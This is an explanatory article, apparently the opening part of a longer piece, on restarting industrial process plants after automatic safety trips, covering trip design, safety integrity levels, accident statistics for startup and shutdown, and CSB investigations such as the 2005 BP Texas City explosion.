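# Restarting after a safety trip, in process plants and AI systems

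## Plant states, alarms and trips

A trip is an automatic protective action that stops an industrial process, or part of one, when a measured value crosses a set limit. Oil refineries, chemical works, gas plants and power stations rely on trips because some of their equipment can burst, burn or explode before a person can intervene. After a trip, the plant stands still in a condition that its designers judged safe. People then have to find out why it stopped and restart it. During the restart, the plant passes through conditions that never occur in steady running.

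In a gas-fired heater, for example, burners inside an insulated box burn fuel gas to heat a liquid that a pump drives through tubes in the box. The American Petroleum Institute (API) describes it similarly in RP 556, its recommended practice for heater instruments and controls. Rodriguez, Abdul Wahab Ali and colleagues, engineers at Saudi Aramco, describe the tubes as divided between a radiant section, which takes heat directly from the flames, and a convection section, which takes it from the hot combustion gas on its way to the stack. Dampers and fans control the flow of air and gas through the box.

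Jeremy Theiss of Marathon Petroleum said his company's heater trips exist to prevent unburned fuel from collecting in the firebox and exploding, and to prevent a tube from rupturing and feeding its contents to the fire. His comments appear in AFPM's *What conditions are tied to fired-heater shutdown interlocks* (2017), the record of a question-and-answer session among American refiners. Overfiring alone can lead to a rupture, because it can heat the tubes past the limits of their metal, as Digital Refining explains.

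### The layers of protection

Plants put several protections between an upset and an accident. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, lists four: ordinary control, an alarm that alerts an operator, a trip, and a relief valve. They should act in that order, each only when the one before it has failed to keep the process under control.

Ordinary control runs the heater from minute to minute. A sensor measures the temperature of the liquid leaving the heater, and a controller compares it with the temperature the operators want. If the liquid is too cool, the controller raises the target for fuel-gas flow, and a second controller opens the fuel valve further until the flow reaches that target. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering presents this pair of controllers as the starting point for designing a heater's fuel control.

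The main international standard on the subject, IEC 61511 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, limits how much protection a designer may credit to an ordinary control system. Its 2003 text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009), and the IEC (2016) has since revised it. Under the 2003 text, unless the control system itself meets the standard, the designer may not credit it with cutting the risk tenfold or more, or assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years). These limits make sense for the heater, because a control system that can close the fuel valve can also open it, and a false temperature reading is enough to make it do so.

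If the regulator on the fuel line fails towards its open position, the gas pressure at the burner climbs. When the pressure reaches a first limit, an alarm sounds in the control room, and the operator may be able to cut the firing or shut a valve by hand. How useful the alarm is depends on the process safety time, which is the interval between the initial failure and the accident that would follow if the trip did not act. An operator watching a tank fill over an hour has plenty of time to respond, but a burner leaves very little. Eric Légaré of the Andeavor refinery in Martinez, California, told the AFPM session that his company allows a delay of one to two seconds between the high-pressure signal and the trip, and one to four seconds for low pressure. Tariq Malik of CITGO objected that nobody can react to an alarm in four seconds. Légaré agreed and suggested that the delay may only prevent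 a blip in the instruments from causing a trip.

So most of the protection has to come from the trip. Scott (2021), in *Application of Functional Safety to a Burner Management System*, traces this same regulator failure on a gas-fired unit. High pressure makes the flame unstable and it goes out, but gas keeps flowing into the hot chamber, where the mixture may ignite and explode. To prevent this, a pressure sensor detects the high pressure, or a flame scanner (an optical sensor aimed at the burner) detects that the flame has gone out. Either signal is enough for the logic to close two shutoff valves. Because the valves stand one behind the other in the fuel line, the gas stops even if only one of them closes.

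Those valves are the final elements, the parts that physically carry out the trip. Sensors, logic and final elements make up the safety instrumented system (SIS). A large plant's SIS carries out many separate trips, and engineers call each one a safety instrumented function.

The calculated reliability of a safety function depends on which parts are counted in it. When the burner in Scott's example trips, the logic also opens a vent between the two shutoff valves and holds the igniter off. Scott leaves both actions out of the function because neither keeps gas from entering the chamber. In another example, a trip on low combustion air, he shows that an analyst who starts from a single sensor and counts all seven outputs of the logic as necessary will never reach the required reliability on paper, and may pay to redesign a system that was already adequate.

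Once the fuel is shut off, gas can no longer build up in the firebox and the heater is in its safe state, meaning that the hazard the trip guards against cannot develop. According to the 2003 text of IEC 61511, some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. Scott's heater design, for example, keeps the combustion air flowing at its previous rate after a trip. States that are each safe alone can also be hazardous together, as when several units relieve their pressure into one flare at the same time.

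Relief devices come last. Pressure in the pipe pushes a relief valve open, so the valve needs neither power nor logic. It protects tubes and piping from overpressure but does nothing about unburned gas in the firebox. Some heaters have explosion doors, panels that open to vent the blast if that gas ignites. The refiners at the AFPM session still had them on some heaters, though Theiss thought newer construction may leave them out.

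These calculations assume that the layers of protection fail independently, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text points out that the same solids that plug a relief valve may also plug the trip's sensor. Sources differ on how strictly control and trip must be separated. Gould says the SIS may not share any sensor, logic or final element with ordinary control. The 2003 standard permits a shared device if analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The difficulty is that a single failure of a shared device can both cause an upset and disable the response to it, as when a shared fuel valve sticks open.

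### Demands and the probability of failure

A demand is an occasion on which a protective function is needed. The glossary of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, also describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". On the heater, each regulator failure that pushes the gas pressure over its limit is a demand on the high-pressure trip.

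The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that the function does not work when the demand comes. It links two frequencies:

frequency of unchecked upsets = frequency of demands × PFD

If, for illustration, the regulator fails open once in ten years and the trip has a PFD of 0.005, high pressure goes unchecked 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. The trip makes unchecked upsets rarer by a factor of 1/PFD, called the risk reduction. The standard sorts functions into safety integrity levels (SIL) by their average PFD.

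| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

A fourth level exists, but the 2003 text advises designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, and to consider changing the process or adding other layers instead.

Most trip failures happen before the trip is needed. A shutoff valve stands open for months, and one that has seized open looks the same as one that works. The ISO definition given in *Probability of Failure on Demand*, an entry in IADC's drilling lexicon, therefore covers failures already present when the demand arrives as well as those the demand causes. Periodic tests find the hidden failures. Scott's example assumes a test every twelve months, so a fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for six months on average. If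 a valve seizes once in fifty years (again an invented figure), it is unable to close for half a year in every fifty, which gives a PFD of 0.01. A second valve lowers the PFD a great deal, unless dirt in the gas seizes both.

Scott gives the high-pressure trip a target of SIL 2, but only as an example, since each company decides how much risk it will tolerate. He also shows how easily the target can be wrong. In one faulty analysis, the check that air has swept the firebox clean before lighting needs to reduce risk by a factor of 1,000, but the instruments that industry rules usually require for that check reach only the low end of SIL 1. A SIL depends on the hazard analysis as well as the equipment, and the analysis can be the weaker of the two.

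A trip can also be spurious, stopping the heater when no hazard was developing, perhaps because a dirty flame scanner no longer detects a healthy flame. Designers reduce spurious trips with short time delays and with voting, where two of three sensors must indicate a hazard before the logic acts. Letting any one sensor trip the heater misses fewer real hazards but causes more spurious trips. Each spurious trip requires an otherwise unnecessary restart. Rodriguez and colleagues report that false trips during startup can also disrupt units downstream and tempt operators to bypass the protection.

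### States and transitions

*Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020), a conference paper based on a CCPS guideline, defines a transient operation as the time when a process is moving from one operating state to another. A start-up takes equipment from a safe, idle state to its safe operating conditions, and a shut-down returns it to the safe, idle state. The paper distinguishes ten start-up and shut-down modes across normal, abnormal and emergency operations. The guideline, a book titled *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, has chapters on five kinds of shutdown (normal, process, facility, unscheduled and emergency) and separately discusses the start-up that follows each.

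A normal startup of the heater begins with the unit cold and idle. A fan purges the firebox with air. Throughout the purge, the logic in Scott's design checks that the air damper is in position and the air pressure is high enough, and it blocks the next step if either condition fails. Engineers call such a required condition a permissive. The igniter then lights a pilot flame, the pilot lights the main burner within a trial period of ten to fifteen seconds, and the operators heat the liquid to its operating temperature.

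A normal shutdown reverses the startup at a pace the operators choose. They reduce the firing, let the liquid cool, close the fuel valves, and purge the firebox again. The heater is then back in the idle state, where a normal startup begins.

Standby is a state between running and idle. The CCPS glossary defines standby equipment as equipment that is not running but should be ready to run, such as an emergency diesel generator. Operators may also put equipment into a temporary standby, or "warm circulation", while they look for the cause of a problem. On the heater, that could mean keeping the liquid moving through warm tubes with the main fire out.

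An abnormal condition need not end in an emergency. The operators may recover by returning the process to normal without stopping it, or they may carry out an unscheduled shutdown using the normal procedure. In an emergency shutdown, a protective system or a person stops the process at once. The trip on high fuel-gas pressure does this automatically, and the 2003 text of IEC 61511 also calls for a manual means, such as a push button, that works independently of the logic.

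Restarting after an emergency shutdown differs from a normal startup because nobody chose the state the plant stopped in. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* lists three questions to answer. Did the shutdown damage the equipment? Did it leave the equipment in a safe state that differs from the usual one? Should the restart follow a different procedure?

None of these states is the heater's normal idle state. If the trip came from a loss of liquid flow, the tubes may have overheated before the fire went out, and a weakened tube can look sound from outside. If it came from high gas pressure, the fuel valves are shut, but the firebox is still hot, the fan is running, and some unburned gas may remain. A procedure written for a cold, empty heater does not cover these conditions. The CCPS guideline therefore has separate timelines for an emergency shut-down that ends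 in the normal idle state and for one that ends in a different safe state.

Four things that happen after a trip are easy to confuse. The process value returns to normal when the gas pressure drops back below its limit, which can happen moments after the valves close, even if nobody has repaired the regulator. The reset is the deliberate act that releases the trip, which stays in force until then. It makes a start possible but does not start anything. The restart is the sequence that takes the heater from its safe state through purge, pilot and main flame to normal operation. The authorization is the decision that this sequence may begin, made on stated evidence by someone entitled to make it.

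## How often accidents happen during startup and shutdown

In 2018 the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published a four-page digest on accidents during startup and shutdown. It opens with the two figures quoted most often on the subject. The CSB wrote that process safety incidents (fires, explosions and releases of hazardous material) "occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations", and that 50% of such incidents in refining happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The CSB took both figures from other sources, and they measure different things.

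### Where the two figures come from

The CSB took the fivefold figure from a 1995 CCPS book, *Guidelines for Safe Process Operations and Maintenance*, which cites a 1992 review by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, *Large Property Damage Losses in the Hydrocarbon-Chemical Industries*. The review covers accidents that destroyed a lot of property, so it would leave out small leaks and fatal accidents that did little damage to the plant. The CSB's digest does not give the number of losses or the hours plants spent starting up, so readers cannot tell from it what "five times" compares.

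The CSB credits the 50% figure to "a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry", and *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018), in the magazine Occupational Health & Safety, repeats that wording. The source is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, two process safety engineers at ExxonMobil Chemical. The article explains how to review startup and shutdown procedures step by step for hazards. Their own data were about 1,200 findings from 27 such reviews, and the findings were weaknesses in procedures and equipment, not accidents. They state in the opening paragraph, as background, that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has "50+%" of its process safety incidents then. At the end of the article, they limit the claim to "medium- and higher-risk"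 incidents.

Ostrowski and Keim cite three 1998 articles by a consultant, I. M. Duguid, for that figure. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, an industry analyst's blog post and not a strong source, reports that the articles were based on 500 incidents. Duguid (2008), *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, uses an expanded version of his database, with 1,000 major-hazard incidents from the oil and chemical industries, including storage terminals. The plant was not in normal operation in 45% of them. The share was 37% for 1940 to 1969, 50% for the 1970s, 47% for the 1980s, 42% for the 1990s and 47% for 2000 to 2005, though the earliest and latest periods contain far fewer incidents than the decades between. So "50%" describes Duguid's collection fairly well, though it is slightly high.

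The definitions behind that share matter more than the few points of rounding. Duguid's category covers maintenance and abnormal operation as well as startup and shutdown. Ostrowski and Keim also define "transient" far more broadly than the conference paper described earlier, which limits the word to startups and shutdowns. Their list includes changes of feedstock, running with a major pump out of service, runaway reactions and "a loss-of-containment event". Under that definition, a pipe that bursts during steady running could count as a transient incident because it burst. Duguid's "abnormal" heading could have the same problem.

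The other half of the claim, "less than 10% of its time", has weaker support. Duguid's 2008 paper counts incidents but gives no operating hours. The 10% looks like an experienced engineer's estimate, and it seems too low to cover all the activities on Ostrowski and Keim's list.

### Converting a share into a rate

A share of incidents means little without the time over which the incidents accumulated. Suppose accidents happen at some hourly rate in normal operation and at *r* times that rate in transient operation, which takes up a fraction *f* of the plant's time. For every 1 − *f* accidents in normal operation there will be *rf* in transient operation, and the transient share *s* of all accidents is

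s = rf / (rf + 1 − f)

Solving for the ratio of the two rates gives

r = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − f) / f]

If half the accidents happen in 5% of the time, *r* is 1 × 0.95/0.05 = 19. If they happen in 10% of the time, *r* is 9, the lowest value consistent with Ostrowski and Keim's sentence. For *r* to be 5 when half the accidents happen during startup, *f* has to be one sixth, which means the plant would spend two months of every year starting up.

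That last result is hard to reconcile with the CSB's digest. Just before giving the fivefold figure, the CSB says CCPS found that a majority of incidents occur during startup, which is "only a small portion of the operating life of a plant". If "five times more often" means five times per hour, and startup takes up 5% of the time, then startup accounts for only 21% of incidents. But the phrase could also mean that the data contained five startup incidents for each one in normal operation. Startup would then account for 83% of incidents, and its hourly rate would be 95 times the normal one, 19 times higher than on the first reading. The digest doesn't make clear which is meant. The 83% looks implausible beside every other dataset described here, which is some reason to prefer the hourly reading, but then the word "majority" is probably wrong.

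The fivefold and 50% figures can both be true of the same plant. The fivefold figure covers only startup, in a collection of expensive losses up to about 1992, while the 50% figure covers everything outside normal operation, in a different collection that runs later. Suppose a plant spends 88% of its time in normal operation, 2% in startup, and 10% in shutdown, maintenance and upsets. If it has 88 accidents in normal operation over some long period, it will have about 10 in startup at five times the hourly rate. Half of all its accidents will fall outside normal operation if the remaining 10% of the time produces another 78, at nearly eight times the normal hourly rate, which is higher than the rate in startup.

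### The CSB's own investigations

After Hurricane Katrina shut plants along the Gulf Coast, the CSB issued *After Katrina* (2005), a warning about restarting them. According to the warning, of 38 significant process incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, three catastrophic ones occurred during the startup of continuous process equipment. They killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

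Three in 38 is 8%, so if startup took up 5% of the time, it would be only 1.6 times as dangerous per hour as everything else. But the count is narrow. The CSB separately mentions other accidents during the startup of batch processes and during maintenance after a power outage, and the word "catastrophic" leaves open whether the other 35 included milder startup accidents. Three cases are also so few that, even if the 38 were a random sample of accidents, a 95% confidence interval for the startup share would run from about 2% to 21%. A 21% share would raise the ratio from 1.6 to five. When the CSB reissued the warning twelve years later as *After Harvey*, it kept most of the text but dropped the count.

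A larger tally appears in CSB's *Key Lessons for Preventing Incidents When Preparing Process Equipment for Maintenance* (2017). The CSB found that 37% of the incidents it had investigated occurred before, during or immediately after maintenance, with 86 deaths and 410 injuries. (The count is 39 of 103, which is nearer 38%.) People sometimes set this figure beside the 50% as though it confirmed it, but it measures something else. The bulletin's appendix assigns each accident to a phase:

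| Phase in the CSB's list | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Online maintenance | 20 |
| Startup | 10 |
| Shutdown | 7 |
| Preparing equipment | 2 |

More than half of the 39 therefore happened during work on equipment that still held hazardous energy, or that workers had isolated from a running process. "Shutdown" in this list often means that the equipment was idle, as when two workers suffocated in a nitrogen-filled vessel. We can learn about the hazards of maintenance from such accidents, but little about the hazards of shutting a plant down.

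Ten of the 103 investigations, just under 10%, involved startup accidents. This may be an undercount, since the list leaves out any startup accident unconnected with maintenance. The danger this implies depends almost entirely on how much time plants spend starting up. If startup takes 5% of the time, the accident rate during startup is about twice the rate at other times. If it takes 2%, or about a week a year, the rate is about five times as high, and at 1% it is nearly 11 times as high. The CSB's record is therefore consistent with the fivefold figure in its digest, but it isn't evidence for that figure.

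The labels are also less certain than they appear in the table. The CSB's 2017 list puts a column explosion at First Chemical in Mississippi under startup, but according to the 2018 digest, the column had been shut down for five weeks and the operators believed it was isolated and on standby. Because the category has ten cases, removing one doubtful case would reduce its share by a tenth.

### Datasets published since 2015

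Few later analyses account for time at risk, but *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) does. William Bridges runs hazard reviews for a consultancy, and Mike Marshall worked at OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. They report that 69% of 47 major process accidents between 1987 and 2010 occurred in non-routine operation. Most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less, so they conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during startup, shutdown or online maintenance. The arithmetic is right, since 69% of accidents in 5% of the time gives a rate 42 times that of the remaining time.

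The 69% of accidents and the 5% of time cover different activities. Online maintenance happens while the plant is running, so its accidents count toward the 69% but its hours don't count toward the 5%. If all non-routine work took up 20% of the time, the ratio would fall to 9. There is also an error in the other direction, because a plant that is shut down for two weeks stands still for much of that time and is in transition for only a few days. Bridges and Marshall add that a poll of more than 50 clients also produced a figure of 70%, but clients of a firm that sells reviews of non-routine operations are not a neutral sample.

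Insurers' data give a lower share. In *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, Clarke (2022) reviewed onshore oil, gas and petrochemical losses above US$50 million for the reinsurer Swiss Re. His percentages come from a 2016 Lloyd's Market Association analysis. Operational failures, rather than equipment failures or other causes, were the main reason for 57% of the losses, and 63% of those occurred in transient operation, which works out to 36% of all losses. Startup was by far the most common trigger. The transient share could be higher, since some of the equipment failures may also have happened during a startup. Clarke doesn't give the share of time that plants spend in transient operation.

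The table applies the formula to each share for three assumed time fractions. None of the fractions is a measurement.

| Source | Transient or non-routine share | Ratio if 5% of time | If 10% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrowski and Keim | 50% | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Duguid | 45% | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Bridges and Marshall | 69% | 42 | 20 | 9 |
| Clarke | 36% | 11 | 5 | 2 |

The choice of what fraction of time to assume for startup and shutdown changes the estimate by a factor of about five, more than the choice of dataset does. Nobody in this literature seems to have measured that fraction.

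By contrast, most of the 557 less severe incidents analysed in *Learning from Dangerous Occurrences in the Chemical Industries* (Hare, Goff and Holroyd, 2015) happened during normal operation. British chemical sites reported them between 2007 and 2013 as "dangerous occurrences", which are releases, fires and similar events that employers must report by law even if nobody is hurt. The paper, from the Health and Safety Laboratory, points out that normal operation is also the most common state for a plant to be in. Most of the fires in the CCPS incident database also started during normal operation, according to an AIChE article.

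These results count against the claim that "most accidents happen during startup", but they are compatible with a higher hourly accident rate during startup and shutdown. If 60% of incidents happened in normal operation, and normal operation took up 95% of the time, the remaining 5% would still have about 13 times as many incidents per hour.

### Severity, cause and exposure

Every high share in the table comes from a collection of large accidents. Startup accidents may be more likely than accidents in normal operation to grow large enough to be included, which would inflate the ratio in the data. If they are twice as likely, the ratio is doubled, and an apparent ratio of 19 means a true ratio of 9.5 for all accidents. This may not matter to an insurer, which pays for large losses, but it will mislead a plant manager who takes "incidents" to include every leak.

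It is hard to tell whether startup accidents are more severe than others. The ten on the CSB's 2017 list killed 36 people, an average of 3.6 per accident, compared with about 1.7 for the other 29. But 15 of the 36 died in a single explosion at a BP refinery in March 2005. Without that explosion, the startup average falls to 2.3.

Timing is also a poor guide to cause. Seven people died at Tesoro's Anacortes refinery in 2010 while workers were starting up heat exchangers after maintenance, but the exchanger that ruptured was a different one, already in service. A count by timing would list these deaths under startup, although the equipment may have had a weakness that any sufficiently large disturbance would have exposed. Such a count could also miss the role of maintenance in a 2008 accident at a Goodyear plant, where an exchanger burst because a valve had stayed closed since an earlier maintenance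 job. Counts by cause still roughly agree with counts by timing. The consultancy Primatech describes an analysis of contributing causes in 68 CSB investigations, in which abnormal and non-routine work was among the top issues. This supports a causal link, but the analysis draws on the same selected accidents and doesn't provide a rate.

Transient operation is more dangerous per hour than normal operation whenever its share of accidents exceeds its share of time. On Clarke's figures, this holds unless plants spend more than 36% of their time in transient operation, and on Duguid's, unless they spend more than 45% of it outside normal operation. Continuous plants don't spend that much time in either. Large accidents are therefore more frequent per hour outside normal operation, even though the exact time spent there is uncertain, and the rate is likely several times higher. The specific ratios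 of five, nineteen and thirty to fifty each depend on a guess about that time. The evidence is thinner for small incidents, and for startup separated from maintenance and upsets. In AIChE's *Project 275*, the outline for the guideline on transient operations, CCPS called startups and shutdowns the highest-risk periods for most manufacturing facilities but gave no number, and the data support little more than that.

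For deciding whether to restart after a trip, the risk of one more startup is more useful than an hourly rate. If a startup takes two days at 19 times the normal hourly accident rate, it carries as much risk as 38 days of steady running. At five times the normal rate, it carries as much as 10 days. Restarting after a spurious trip exposes a plant that was in no danger to this risk. Calculating the actual risk per startup would require knowing how many startups plants attempt and how many end in an accident, but none of these sources includes a count of startups.

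## Why startup, shutdown and recovery are dangerous

The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) examined the control-system records of all 19 startups of a distillation section at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, between April 2000 and March 2005. The operators kept both the liquid level within the range of its instrument and the pressure within its alarm limit in only one of them. Seventeen others went outside one or both of those limits without an explosion, and the refinery's managers investigated none of the seventeen. The last startup, on 23 March 2005, ended in an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180.

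Those limits were hard to keep, partly for physical reasons and partly because of how people work during a startup. The same problems recur, usually several at once, in other accidents the CSB has investigated.

### Conditions outside the normal range

Designers choose instruments and relief equipment mainly for a plant's normal operating conditions. During startup, temperatures, levels and flows begin far from those conditions. Until operators bring them there, an instrument may be outside its range or measuring a liquid much hotter or colder than the one it was set up for.

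The 170-foot tower at Texas City separated a hydrocarbon mixture into a light part and a heavy part, which left from the bottom. Liquid normally filled only the bottom few feet, so the level instrument covered just a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. The startup procedure specified a reading of 50%, or about 6.5 feet. In the early hours of 23 March, an operator filled the tower until the instrument read 99%. That reading should have meant a level of nine feet, but the actual level was 13 feet. An alarm sounded at 72% as the tower filled, but a separate alarm set for 78% failed to sound.

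The day shift restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m. The operator at the control board kept the bottom outlet valve closed, partly because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, so liquid flowed into the tower for three hours without draining. The CSB later calculated the actual liquid levels in the tower.

| Time | Level on the instrument | Real level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
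| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the falling readings didn't worry him. They probably fell because the liquid became less dense as it warmed. Once liquid covered the instrument completely, the reading still changed with density but no longer rose with the level.

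At 12:59 p.m. liquid began to leave the tower. Draining the tower was the right correction, but it came too late and at first made things worse. The outgoing liquid was hot and warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The liquid in the tower expanded and approached its boiling point, so the level kept rising even after the total amount of liquid had begun to fall. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, which ran down the outside of the tower to three relief valves 148 feet below. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and they opened.

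The relief valves worked, but the designers had expected them to discharge mainly vapor. For six minutes the valves discharged liquid, which overfilled a drum and shot out of its 113-foot stack. The liquid evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud, which ignited at 1:20 p.m., most likely when an idling diesel truck backfired.

The tower had no trip on high level, but the furnace that heated it had a trip that cut the fuel if too little liquid flowed through the furnace tubes. The operators knew that a low tower level would trip the furnace and end the startup, so they habitually kept the level high, which brought the tower closer to overfilling. Over the 19 startups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for slightly more than five. CSB investigators concluded that the operators were aware of the danger of too little liquid but not of too much.

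A shutdown can also take a process through a dangerous range of composition. Hydrocarbon vapor needs air to burn, so a vessel that holds only vapor or only air cannot explode internally. But if air replaces the vapor directly, the mixture becomes flammable partway through. Operators avoid this by displacing the vapor with an inert gas such as nitrogen before any air enters, and by keeping every path for air closed until then. During a 2018 shutdown at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, air and hydrocarbons mixed inside the equipment and exploded. This would have been less likely in normal running, when air and hydrocarbons stay apart.

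### Material in the wrong place

The safe state after a trip is safe only from the hazard that the trip guards against. Closing the heater's fuel valves does not remove heat stored in the brickwork, relieve pressure in another vessel, or stop a chemical from reacting after the flow stops. A stopped plant can therefore become more dangerous the longer it stands.

In October 2002, a 145-foot distillation column exploded at the First Chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, five weeks after operators had shut it down. They had left about 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene in it, a chemical that decomposes if it gets too hot. According to the CSB digest on startups and shutdowns, steam leaked through closed manual valves and kept heating the liquid. In the last days before the explosion, the liquid began to form unstable compounds, and the reaction ran out of control. The explosion injured three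 workers and started several fires.

While a column is running, fresh liquid continually replaces what is inside, so little of it stays hot for long, and people watch the temperature. In the idle column, the same liquid sat for weeks over the heat source, which the operators thought they had isolated. The CSB found that the company lacked an effective system for evaluating hazards and for sharing safety information between different parts of the plant.

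The CSB advises operators not to rely on a single closed valve. They can instead bolt a solid plate into the pipe, disconnect the pipe, or close two valves with an open drain between them, much like the arrangement on the heater's fuel line. They also need to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby, and to have a written rule for when to empty it.

Maintenance crews can also leave material inside equipment. At ExxonMobil's refinery in Baytown, Texas, in March 2024, two tubes ruptured in a fired heater and released about 250,000 pounds of hydrogen and naphtha into the flames. The company found fire blankets and insulation inside the failed tubes, probably left there during maintenance that had ended three weeks earlier, according to the second volume of the CSB's *Incident Reports*, released in March 2025. The debris restricted the flow, and the tubes overheated.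 Three days before the rupture, alarms had indicated a temperature above the 1,200°F limit, and the operators had cut back the fuel in response. Before restarting, the refinery had checked the outside of the piping and valves but not the inside.

The heater had been back in service for some time by then, so a count that sorts accidents by when they happened might misclassify this one too.

In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), Trish Kerin, an Australian process safety engineer, recalls walking through a gas plant shortly before its final checks and seeing a pipe joint without a gasket. The company delayed the startup and examined every joint its crews had opened. Nine or ten had no gasket, and each would have leaked gas once the pressure rose.

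### Uncertainty about the plant's true state

After a trip or an abandoned startup, operators have to find out what state the equipment is in, but the event may have affected the instruments they need to do this. Three men died in this situation at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, on 13 March 2001.

The plant made a hard nylon. A reactor produced molten, partly finished plastic, and an extruder, a machine with turning screws inside a barrel, completed it. For the first part of each startup, operators sent the reactor's output to a 750-gallon waste vessel called the polymer catch tank. This originally lasted 30 minutes, but by 2001 it lasted 50, and nobody had reviewed the effects of the extra plastic.

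The CSB's *Thermal Decomposition Incident* (2002) gives a timeline of the failed startup. Operators introduced raw material at 1:29 p.m. on 12 March. At 2:17 they tried to start the extruder, but the screws would not turn, probably because ash from a small fire had jammed them. The crew had skipped a test run of one or two minutes that the startup checklist required before any plastic was made, and that would probably have revealed the fault. They kept trying to get the extruder working while more molten plastic flowed into the tank. Supervisors gave up at 2:35, and the operators began flushing the system with solvent, which carried still more plastic into the tank. At 3:45 an engineer saw vapor leaking from the tank's cover. Ten minutes later the operators diverted the flow to another vessel.

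At the end of a normal shutdown, steam passes through the catch tank and cools the plastic. This time, the diversion also caused the steam to bypass the tank.

Nothing more entered the tank. The plastic against its walls hardened into a layer three to five inches thick, but the core stayed molten and slowly decomposed, giving off gas. The molten plastic foamed, filled the tank, pushed into the vent pipe and solidified there, trapping the gas. The pressure gauge was on the vent piping, where hardened plastic could cut it off from the tank. The level detector was missing because workers often damaged it when cleaning the tank. The drains, which workers should have used to check for pressure, were often plugged, and the CSB could not determine whether anyone tried them that night.

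At 2:25 a.m. a maintenance technician and two operators started to unbolt a tank's cover. The tank had held no pressure when workers opened it on earlier occasions. After the men had removed 22 of the 44 bolts, the rest broke, and the 1,750-pound cover and a mass of hot plastic struck all three of them. Nothing had entered the tank for nearly eleven hours, but it had become more dangerous during that time.

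According to the CSB, staff at the plant did not know that the plastic could decompose and build up pressure if it stayed hot. Amoco had never systematically reviewed the process for unintended reactions, although its own researchers had shown that the plastic could decompose at processing temperatures. Company procedures also required workers to verify that a vessel was not under pressure before they opened it, but did not tell them what to do if they could not verify this. The CSB recommended that work stop in that case until more senior managers had reviewed it.

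The day shift at Texas City also began with incomplete information. The night crew had filled the equipment and then stopped the startup partway. The operator who did the filling worked from a different control room, left about an hour before his shift ended, and kept no record of the steps he had completed. The logbook had one line: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The day operator took it to mean that the tower contained liquid, but he didn't know that the heat exchangers and piping were full too.

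### Manual control and too many tasks

An automatic controller usually works best near the conditions engineers tuned it for. During a startup, flows are just beginning and levels are swinging, so operators often take over by hand. The CSB's warning after Hurricane Katrina listed manual control as one reason startups need more attention than normal running, along with the number of activities happening at once.

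At Texas City, the tower's level swung severely in most of the 19 startups. Operators often switched the outlet valve to manual to control the swings, although the procedure called for automatic control set to 50%. On the day of the accident, automatic control would probably have prevented the overflow even with the faulty instrument. The instrument still read 78% ten minutes before the overflow, and a controller set to 50% would have opened the valve hours earlier.

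One person at the control board was running three process units that day. BP estimated that the three units took about 10.5 hours of work per 12-hour shift when all were running steadily. If the work was split evenly among the units and the startup doubled it for one of them, the total would be 14 hours. This calculation is rough, but the CSB report cites a study in which an operator's workload more than doubled during an upset.

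The display at Texas City made the operators' job harder because it showed the flow into the tower and the flow out on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the balance. In steady running the two flows are equal, so there is little need to compare them. During a startup, more liquid enters than leaves, and the tower fills. The outflow reading was also wrong, indicating about 4,100 barrels a day when almost nothing was leaving. Even so, an operator who had compared that reading with the feed of 20,000 barrels a day would have seen that the tower was filling.

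BP had several chances to provide more help. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second board operator for startups, and an experienced supervisor raised the matter again five months before the accident. On the day of the accident, the only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with his experience took over. Two experienced operators who could have helped were working on a neighboring unit. The crew had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the CSB thought they were probably tired.

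### Procedures that people rarely practise

The board operator at Texas City had six years' experience at the controls but had taken part in only four startups in the previous five years, compared with hundreds of shifts of normal running. Startups after an emergency are even rarer, and may require a sequence of steps that the written instructions don't cover. The Texas City procedure covered a single continuous startup and did not explain how to stop partway and hand over to another crew.

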